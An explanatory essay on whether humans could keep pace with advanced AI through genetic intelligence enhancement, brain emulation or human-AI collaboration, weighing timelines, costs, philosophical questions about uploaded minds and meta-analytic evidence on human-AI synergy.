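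**Germline editing** changes the DNA in an egg, sperm, embryo or stem cell that will give rise to a child. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, twin girls in whom he had targeted a single gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect, so a large gain would require a great many edits to one cell, and editing tools can damage DNA outside their target.

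Benson-Tilsen estimates that these stronger methods could add about 50 IQ points. He starts with a published genetic score that explains just over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which means its correlation with IQ is a little more than one third. If a laboratory could produce a genome that scores 10 standard deviations above average, the child's expected IQ would be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average. By comparison, choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by 1.1 standard deviations.

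The arithmetic is simple, but it rests on several assumptions:

- **The score keeps working far outside the normal range.** Nobody alive has a genome that scores 10 standard deviations above average. Variants that each help a little in ordinary people might not add up when someone has nearly all of them, and their side effects might.
- **The score is as accurate as it looks.** With the 4.9 per cent that Gusev gives for siblings, the gain would be about 33 points. With Nucleus's 19 per cent, it would be about 65.
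- **Biologists can produce the cell.** Benson-Tilsen thinks iterated meiotic selection could do it in a few months for very roughly $100,000, but only once somebody has made meiosis work in cells that keep growing in a dish.
- **The cell can become a healthy baby.** Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes switch on in the embryo. Nobody fully understands which marks a healthy embryo needs or how to put them on a laboratory-grown cell. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck.

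Even if all of this works, a child of average parents would have an expected IQ of about 150. Benson-Tilsen's goal is an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above average, so reaching it would also require better scores, stronger selection or unusually intelligent parents.

### Changing the adult brain

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. **Adult gene editing** would put helpful variants into an adult's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Much of the benefit of a good variant presumably comes while the brain is developing, and by adulthood many of the relevant genes are no longer active. The biggest practical problem is getting an editing tool into billions of cells, which the skull, the immune system and the blood-brain barrier all make difficult.

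**Drugs** are much easier to deliver, but no known drug produces a large increase in general intelligence. Stimulants can help people stay awake and concentrate, but they don't enable people to solve much harder problems, and raising the dose eventually makes performance worse. Algernon's law applies strongly here, because if a little more of some chemical were enough to make people smarter, the body could presumably have made it.

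A more ambitious idea is to find the signalling molecules that control brain development and use them to give adults back a child's ability to learn. Benson-Tilsen says he has not looked into this enough to know whether it makes sense. The treatment might have unpredictable effects on an adult's mind, and some connections that the brain pruned in childhood may be permanently lost.

In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen argues that methods for making adults smarter might not arrive before reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes of future children. Geneticists can learn from the huge number of people already alive, but someone testing a brain treatment might wait a year for one result from one volunteer. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it makes a human better at philosophy. Since nobody knows which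 treatment would work, researchers would probably have to run many slow experiments one after another. He thinks this would take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, though he says he could easily be wrong.

### How long would it take?

The dates below are rough. They assume that someone needs to be about 20 to contribute, and the dates for the stronger methods also assume that the research goes well.

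| Method | Expected gain | Main unsolved step | Earliest benefit from an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 3 to 7 points | Scores that are more accurate between siblings | Mid-2040s |
| Iterated selection | Perhaps 50 points | Healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells | Around 2050 to 2060 |
| Germline editing | Similar in theory | Many safe edits in a cell that can become a baby | Around 2050 to 2060 |
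| Adult gene editing | 30 to 45 points at best | Delivery to enough brain cells | Unknown, probably decades |
| Drugs | Little or no gain in general intelligence | Finding one that works | Now for alertness, otherwise unknown |

The stronger genetic methods might take longer than this. Under Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), one commenter suggests that $200 million to $1 billion could make them technically possible in five to ten years. Another thinks one lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone attempted larger changes, and guesses this would take about 50 years. The slower approach seems closer to how medicine usually treats experiments on children.

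A child born in 2030 will be 20 in 2050, which is far too late on the shorter AI forecasts and only just in time on the longer ones. Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

He does not think anyone should be confident that it will. He argues that today's AI mostly learned its skills by copying what people had already worked out, and is still far behind people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. Forecasts of slow progress have done poorly over the past 18 months, which is a reason to be wary of his argument but does not rule out a long delay.

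Even a small chance of a delay could justify the work. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any year in which it does not yet exist, there is a 29 per cent chance that it will still not exist in 24 years, around 2050. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, this falls to 8 per cent. Using the same model, Benson-Tilsen calculates that having a solution to the dangers of AI in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points at the 5 per cent rate and 1 point at the 10 per cent rate. He assumes that AGI without such a solution would kill everyone.

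### Smarter people to make AI safe

Biology is very unlikely to help people compete with superintelligence. A gain of 50 IQ points would be enormous by human standards, but a person's genes are mostly fixed at conception, and each gifted child takes two decades to raise. AI companies, by contrast, release better systems every few months and can run thousands of copies of their best one.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen share a less demanding hope, that smarter people might solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. The alignment problem is how to make a very capable AI pursue goals that are good for humanity.

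The idea has been around for some time. In its *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, described iterated selection as strategically important for developing friendly AI. Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, says Yudkowsky now sees human intelligence amplification (HIA) as a way out, perhaps the main one, if the world can first delay AGI.

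Benson-Tilsen mainly argues that alignment research is short of ideas. Engineers usually learn from failures, such as collapsed bridges, but if the first misaligned AGI kills everyone, nobody gets to try again. Researchers would have to understand the problem in advance, and extra intelligence should help most with that. He also thinks that smarter AI developers would be quicker to see the danger and stop.

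He also makes a more general argument, known as the reversal test. Making everyone less intelligent would presumably not reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so more intelligence would probably make people safer. This argument is suggestive at best, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them.

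The plan depends on slowing AI, probably for 25 years or more. Benson-Tilsen thinks a pause and smarter people each depend on the other. Governments could detect and stop huge training runs, but theorists could keep looking for new ideas on ordinary computers, so a ban might eventually fail. Smarter people would give humanity a way to use the pause. In his view, having them a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. The hardest part may be that people of ordinary intelligence would have to agree on the pause and keep it going until the children grew up.

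### Could smarter people make things worse?

Benson-Tilsen himself presents much of the case against his plan in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He does not believe every argument, but he says some give him real pause.

The most serious concern is that extra intelligence might help people build AGI more than it helps them make AGI safe. Developers can test an idea, see whether the system improves and combine it with other ideas, so many people can work on different parts at once. Alignment researchers cannot yet study the systems they are most worried about. They often make progress by learning why a whole approach will fail, which gives the next person less to build on. AI development also pays far better than alignment research. Even if both kinds of research sped up equally, AGI would arrive sooner and society would have less time to prepare.

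Regulation might not speed up at all. Persuading politicians and the public takes meetings, explanations and time for people to change their minds, and a few thousand brilliant young adults would not speed this up much. If they were better at getting around the rules than officials were at enforcing them, regulators might fall further behind.

The first parents to use a controversial technology may also be unusually willing to break norms and unusually optimistic about technology. They could pass on those attitudes, or push their children towards ambitious AI projects. If other people treated the children badly because of how they were conceived, some might grow up caring less about what happens to society.

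A simpler objection from one commenter is that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter concludes that intelligence may have surprisingly little to do with judging which problems matter most. Benson-Tilsen replies that he is still thinking this through, but he expects to conclude that raising intelligence would be very valuable anyway, and that finding ways to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, would also be valuable. The problem may be especially serious for genetic methods, because laboratories can only select for traits they can measure, and they have no test for wisdom comparable to those for IQ.

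## Could people be uploaded, or enhanced later by AI?

Uploading, which researchers call whole brain emulation, would copy an adult's brain, so nobody would have to wait for a genetically improved child to grow up. Engineers could also duplicate the copy, edit it and run it faster than a biological brain. That makes uploading the only kind of augmentation that might let people keep pace with AI for long.

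An upload has to do more than imitate someone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would work through the same internal processes as the person's brain, so it could recall the real memory or report that it had none.

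### How to copy a brain

1. **Record the living brain.** Researchers use microscopes or electrodes to measure when neurons fire, which helps them work out how each kind of cell responds to its inputs.
2. **Preserve and scan it.** After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
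3. **Trace the wiring.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a **connectome**, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
4. **Model the cells.** Each neuron becomes a set of equations with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. Researchers tune these until the digital neurons fire like real ones.
5. **Run the model.** A computer calculates how signals pass through the network, which also needs a real or virtual body to supply its senses and carry out its movements.

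An emulation needs more than the wiring map. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. In one experiment on worms, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. An emulation also needs rules for how connections change with experience, or it could not form new memories.

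### From worms to people

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models do so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About ten complete maps | Crawl and respond to simple cues |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brains of both sexes | Reproduce activity involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Simulate the cortex without a complete wiring map |
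| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Run simplified neurons with mostly guessed wiring |

Scientists published the first worm connectome in 1986, but nobody has fully emulated a worm. Critics often cite this as evidence that emulation won't work. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press, 2026) that researchers still lack good enough recordings of neural activity. A crawling worm twists and swings its head too quickly for software to follow each cell, and the best recordings cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a complete connectome can be available for 40 years without leading to an emulation.

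Work on flies has produced more impressive results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model based on the wiring of an entire fly brain. When they sent sugar signals to its taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model could not fly or learn. The start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu works, has since connected the model to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the virtual fly rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Eon called this the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours, but when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had not released the link between brain and body.

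In September 2026, Google and its partners announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord containing 166,000 neurons, and people soon connected it to video games. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, counted hundreds of these demonstrations. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how they worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the creator of the best-known demonstration admitted the system had learned one music track and could not play others. Most of the demonstrations Mineault could check did not run the whole way from the fly's senses to its movements.

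The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers have simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, but the largest piece of mouse brain anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre.

The same is true for humans. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed. It was a test of computing power rather than a copy of a particular person. Schons explains that the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan a million times coarser than the width of a cell.

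A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and recording would have to improve by an even larger factor. The best optical methods sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that a human brain would need 17 trillion a second, 860,000 times as many.

### Cost and timing

Recent maps of small brains cost $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons expects software to do nearly all the checking soon, which would cut the cost to about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. His optimistic estimates for complete emulations are even lower, presumably because he expects equipment to get cheaper.

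| First good emulation | Cost | Date | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | About $100 million | 2029 to 2034 | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

These are educated guesses based on conversations with experts, and the later ones assume that the fly or fish emulation succeeds. People in the field disagree widely even about mice. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, while MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect the wiring map alone to take another 10 to 15 years. Eon's date looks very hard to meet without that map. The field is also short of money and people, with fewer than 500 researchers worldwide working directly on emulation.

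### Could an upload keep pace with AI?

The neurons in an enhanced biological brain still fire at biological speeds, and training another expert still takes decades. An upload would run faster on faster computers, and one good engineer could be copied a thousand times overnight. If a change to an upload's mind went wrong, somebody could restore a backup, which is impossible with a biological brain. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* describes the economic result of uploading as "copyable human capital".

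The first uploads would have few of these advantages. Making the Fudan simulation run at normal speed would take about seven doublings in computing speed, and a realistic brain would need far more calculation. Schons estimates that even the simplest human model would need 20,000 GPUs. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, one upload would cost $40,000 an hour, so hiring the original person would almost always be cheaper.

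AI is also software, so its developers can already speed up, copy and edit it, and they don't have to preserve anyone's memories or personality. An upload would probably need so much editing to keep up with the best AI that it would be doubtful whether the original person was still there.

Partial success at uploading might also produce new AI before it preserves anyone. Researchers who understood how the brain's circuits learn and reason could build a similar system without copying a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Such an emulation would in effect be a human-like AI not based on any one person's life. Some researchers would welcome this, since an AI built like a human brain might be easier to align with human values. Schons began with a similar hope but has become less certain, partly because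 AI is advancing so quickly.

Copying a particular person is harder because any details missing from the measurements must be guessed. In The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, researchers led by Ruohan Zhang propose combining detailed maps of small regions, statistics about typical wiring and scans of the individual. The resulting copy could be useful in medicine, but its finer details would come from an average brain. Stanford has a five-year plan to collect data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

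### Would an upload be conscious?

A being is conscious if it has subjective experience, such as the experience of seeing red. Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right organisation is enough, whatever the parts are made of. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) defends functionalism with a thought experiment about gradually replacing a brain's parts.

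Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so you behave the same and insist that nothing has changed. The surgeon then replaces the next neuron, and eventually all of them. There are three possibilities for your consciousness:

- **It vanishes suddenly.** One tiny replacement would then take you from full experience to none at all, which seems extremely unlikely.
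- **It fades.** Halfway through, you might see only in black and white, yet you would still describe the colours of a sunset and believe you saw them. You would be badly wrong about your own experience while your mind seemed to work perfectly.
- **It stays.** Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, and concludes that a complete upload would be conscious too.

The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. It also assumes that experience is unlikely to fade without the person noticing, but people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. But they bump into furniture, while the person in the thought experiment could still catch a ball.

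A harder problem is that the chips would make a person say exactly the same things whether or not their experience had disappeared. Chalmers predicts that people will stop doubting that uploads are conscious once they have friends who are partly uploaded and behave normally. He may be right about that, but their belief would not be much evidence that the friends were conscious.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more cautious. In her book *Artificial You* (2019), she warns that people who try to merge with AI might end their own lives without realising it. Chips might not support consciousness, and even if they do, the result of a large enough change might be a different person. She suggests putting chips into small parts of the brain involved in conscious experience and checking whether patients lose anything. A reported loss would be a strong warning, but a patient who felt fine would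 be less reassuring, for the same reason as Chalmers's friends.

### Would it be the same person?

A conscious upload could still be somebody else. Chalmers points out that a perfect identical twin could have the same organisation and experiences as you, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not save you.

He gives one argument on each side. Suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him. The biological Dave goes home to his family, and it seems natural to call the digital one a copy. If the copy isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see why destroying the original would turn the copy into Dave.

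On the other side, suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with digital parts each month for 100 months. It would be strange if any one operation turned him into someone else, so the fully digital Dave at the end seems to be the same man. If he survives the replacement over 100 months, he should also survive it over a few hours or seconds, and perhaps all at once.

Both arguments have possible replies. Dave might survive as both the original and the copy, or survival might depend on passing through the intermediate stages. Philosophers have not settled the question. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilds the body from new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before any upload that destroyed his brain. He would happily choose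 gradual replacement.

The method he trusts most would need something like tiny robots that learn to imitate each neuron and then replace it, which don't exist. The method researchers are developing requires slicing a dead brain, and it may well be the first kind of uploading to work.

Whether uploading counts as people adapting depends partly on how it happens. If functionalism is right, gradually replacing a brain could plausibly count as augmentation. Scanning a dead brain might be augmentation, or it might replace the person with a new mind that has their memories. Generic emulations would be replacements. Nobody could easily tell the difference from outside, because the uploads would keep the same names and friends and would sincerely say they had survived. A whole population could therefore be uploaded and wrongly believe it had survived.

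### Could AI enhance people later?

Even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation falls after most forecasts of AGI. Some people therefore expect superintelligence to come first and then do the research needed to upload or enhance everyone. This would require the AI to help people, the research to go quickly and people to agree to the changes.

**Help is not guaranteed.** Developers would need to solve the alignment problem, and whoever controlled the AI would have to spend its time and computers on enhancing people. Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to reconstruct everyone who has ever lived. He considers leaving money in a bank to pay them, but is unsure banks will still matter. He plans instead to write about uploading, hoping they will reconstruct him to prove him wrong.

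**AI cannot speed up every step of brain mapping.** In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would need $7 billion to $21 billion of human checking, plus five years of imaging on 20 electron microscopes. Google has since built a tracing tool that cuts the checking about 80-fold, which would lower that cost to between $90 million and $260 million. But better software doesn't speed up the imaging. More or faster microscopes could help, though technicians would still have to wait for chemicals to soak into the tissue.

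Trials have a similar limit. If a side effect takes ten years to appear, researchers need ten years to see it, unless they can predict it from a model they already trust. AI could run many trials at once, but it could not make a genetically enhanced child grow up faster. Uploads might be quicker to test, since a fast computer could run years of an upload's life in months. A superintelligence might also find ways to avoid these delays that nobody has thought of.

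**Consent would be difficult to obtain.** Patients would probably have to rely on the AI that designed a treatment to explain its risks. If researchers tested changes on uploads first, they might be experimenting on conscious people who could suffer and had never agreed to take part.

People alive today could die before uploading becomes possible. Some companies preserve brains after death in the hope that future technology can revive or upload them, and Sam Altman joined one company's waiting list in 2018 with a $10,000 deposit. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* describes a survey of more than 300 American doctors, whose median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for revival. However, doctors are not experts in emulation, and the estimate does not include the chance that anyone in the future would try to revive the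 people preserved.

If the AI did help, people might gain better memories, longer lives and an understanding of things that no human can grasp now. They would still probably be unable to compete with it, because it would already be ahead when it began enhancing them and could keep improving itself as it did so. People could become its equals only if it shared its improvements as fast as it made them, or stopped making them.

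## When does a person with AI beat the AI alone?

Collaboration needs no surgery or breakthrough in biology, so it is clearly feasible in time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew survey from late 2025 in which 21 per cent of American workers said they did at least some of their work with AI. It is harder to tell whether collaboration will stay useful, because a person can do much better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

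**Gain over the person alone** is how much better someone does with AI than without it. **Human-AI synergy** means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments by one group of researchers in which AI helped people, but only one in which the combination beat the AI alone. In the first, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, so adding people made it less accurate. In the second, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent, the AI scored 73 per cent and the two together scored 90 per cent. This is called synergy because the combination did better than either alone.

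Most claims that collaboration works compare a person using AI with the person alone, partly because many workplaces must keep a person involved for legal or safety reasons. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that medical studies should ask whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it, since regulators require human oversight anyway. That comparison is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool for its doctors, but it doesn't show whether doctors with AI outperform the AI alone, which matters more as AI gets better.

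People's own impressions of how much AI helps them are even less reliable. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

### What do the experiments show on average?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Most used older kinds of AI, and all measured how well the person and the AI performed alone and together. In October 2026 the same researchers released an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), combined 1,955 results from 420 papers.

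| Meta-analysis | Pair compared with the person alone | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older AI | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| October 2026, generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 |

The numbers are effect sizes, meaning the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 marks, an effect of 0.53 is worth about 5 marks. If scores are bell-shaped, that effect would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70 per cent of people working alone. An effect of −0.35 would put the average pair of person and AI ahead of only about 36 per cent of the results that the better of the two gets alone.

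People usually do better with AI than without it, but a person with AI usually doesn't beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone. There is much less evidence for the second point, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The test is also slightly harsh on the person with AI, because scores vary by luck and whichever of the two scored higher alone was probably a little luckier.

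The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that collaboration is getting worse, because the margins of error (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18) overlap.

The best predictor of synergy in the 2024 analysis was whether the person or the AI was better alone. Combining them produced synergy when the person was better (an effect of +0.46), but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, synergy will become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

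The effect also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 for choosing between fixed options, such as "fake" or "genuine", and +0.19 for creating something, such as a text or a picture. The second average came from only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero. Creative work may suit collaboration because it combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI also seems to help. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show much. The 2026 update found that experiments that divided the work had larger gains over the person alone and better results on the synergy test. The division may not have caused the improvement, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The update also compared many features of the experiments without correcting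 for the number of comparisons, which makes chance findings more likely.

Results vary widely around these averages. In the update, about 93 per cent of the variation seems to reflect real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments covered different jobs, people and AI systems, and measured anything from speed to creativity. An average of −0.35 is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular accountant should work with a particular AI.

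The update also has an unusual weakness, because AI systems did nearly all the work. They searched 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different company checked another 30. This second AI agreed with 90 per cent of the initial decisions about which papers might qualify and 83 per cent of the later decisions based on the full text. It found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But a check of 30 papers can find no errors even when as many as one paper in ten contains them, and the two AI systems could make the same mistakes.

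Still, the main finding does not depend on a few extreme experiments. Removing the outliers shrank the effect, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, from −0.35 to −0.20, but it stayed negative. The gain over the person alone may be somewhat inflated, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems in it are probably weaker than today's.

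### How many errors does the person need to catch?

Simple arithmetic shows why it is so hard to improve on a good AI. Suppose the AI gives the right answer with probability *a*. A person checks every answer, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The pair's accuracy is then:

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *fa*

The pair beats the AI alone only if the person fixes more errors than they introduce. This means *c*(1 − *a*) has to be greater than *fa*, where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the person fixes, and *f* is the share of the AI's right answers that the person changes to wrong ones.

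If an AI is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and a person overturns 5 per cent of its right answers, the person introduces 45 errors. The AI made 100 errors of its own, so the person has to fix more than 45 of them for the pair to do better than the AI alone. The table shows how quickly this gets harder as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | New errors if the person overturns 5% of right answers | Share of the AI's errors the person must fix |
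|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 40 | More than 20% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | More than 45% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | More than 95% |
| 99% | 10 | 49.5 | Impossible |

An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 answers. Even a person who caught all ten would make the result worse, because they would also change about 50 right answers to wrong ones. They would improve the result only if they overturned fewer than one right answer in 99.

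These figures assume that the person checks everything. The result can be very different if the person and the AI divide the cases between them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 800 are routine and 200 are unusual. The AI gets 98 per cent of the routine cases right but only 58 per cent of the unusual ones, or 90 per cent overall. The person gets 90 per cent of the routine cases and 80 per cent of the unusual ones right, or 88 per cent overall. If the AI handles the routine cases and the person handles the unusual ones, together they get 944 right, or 94.4 per cent.

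The improvement comes entirely from sorting the cases well. If the person took 200 cases at random instead, accuracy would be 89.6 per cent, slightly worse than the AI alone.

Selective checking works in a similar way. Suppose the AI is 99 per cent accurate, and a person checks only the 50 cases out of 1,000 that a warning system flags, which include eight of the AI's ten errors. If the person fixes half of the eight errors and overturns 5 per cent of the 42 right answers, they fix four errors and introduce about two. Accuracy rises to about 99.2 per cent. If they checked all 1,000 cases and fixed and introduced errors at the same rates, accuracy would fall below 95 per cent.

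It is hard to find a good warning that the AI may be wrong. The AI's stated confidence may not be enough. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models mostly gave confidence levels of 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were right.

### Do real experts improve on the AI?

The best recent medical evidence comes from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 American doctors. The doctors worked through up to six difficult cases based on real patients, with help from an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Some could use the assistant from the start. Others wrote down their own answers first, then got the AI's second opinion and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed. A separate group of doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

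Doctors who had not yet seen the AI's opinion scored 75 per cent. Those who used it as a second opinion scored 82 per cent, and those who used it from the start scored 85 per cent. The AI alone scored 87 per cent according to the paper's results section, though the abstract says 90. The researchers found no significant difference between the AI and either group of doctors using it. The AI therefore helped the doctors a lot, but there was no evidence that they did better than the AI alone. The AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the researchers could have missed a small difference in either direction.

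The result was still better than in an earlier trial from 2024, which gave 50 doctors difficult cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76 per cent with the AI and 74 without it, while the AI alone scored 92 per cent. Nobody tested why the doctors gained so little. Everett and colleagues designed their assistant to encourage more discussion, which may have helped.

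Their trial also showed how easily a second opinion can lose its independence, which makes it less likely to catch a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but they had already given it those answers, and the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin disease, provides real numbers for the formula. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctor saw the answer of an AI called CORA, along with passages from medical sources, and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

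The published counts imply that CORA alone would have scored 87.5 per cent. The doctors' final answers were right in about 34 per cent of the cases CORA got wrong, and wrong in about 10 per cent of the cases it got right. To offset these errors and match CORA's score, the doctors would have needed to correct about 73 per cent of CORA's mistakes.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
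| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, 2024 trial | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82 to 85% |
| Skin disease, Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |

The doctors knew enough to do better with CORA than CORA did alone. In 48 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, the doctor's first answer had been right. Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have scored 94 per cent, but the doctors often trusted the wrong answer.

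In 2024 Woelfle and colleagues tested people and AI on judging the quality of systematic reviews, which are papers that gather all the evidence on a question. People and AI together were 89 to 96 per cent accurate, better than either alone, according to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). AI has improved a great deal since then, so people might add less now.

More recent work suggests that organisation matters as well as skill. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions in which teams worked on scientific data problems, with software playing the part of the humans. Adding members could make a team do worse when nobody coordinated the work. Results improved, most clearly in teams of three, when the team had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. Because the humans were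 simulated, the results are stronger evidence about how to organise a team than about what people contribute.

### Can people learn when to trust AI?

People can rely on AI too much or too little. **Over-reliance** means accepting its advice when it is wrong. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which radiologists judged mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. More experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, but by less.

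**Under-reliance** means rejecting advice that is right. Autor and Manyika's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an AI that read chest X-rays better than two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They often overrode the AI when it was confident, and followed it when it was uncertain and their own judgement was better.

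Showing people the evidence behind an AI's answer can make over-reliance worse. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only two of the 25 where no source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that doctors can mistake a passage on the right disease for proof when it doesn't answer the question.

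Defenders of collaboration reply that these experiments give people almost no chance to learn. Like a new colleague, an AI takes time to understand, and people learn when to trust it by seeing whether its advice turns out to be right, which CORA's users never found out.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to test this idea. The typical study had one session, about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten of the 74 papers gave feedback to any participants.

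Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the average effect of combining them was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. In those studies, the effect was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, and the data were about 21 times more likely if feedback mattered than if it made no difference.

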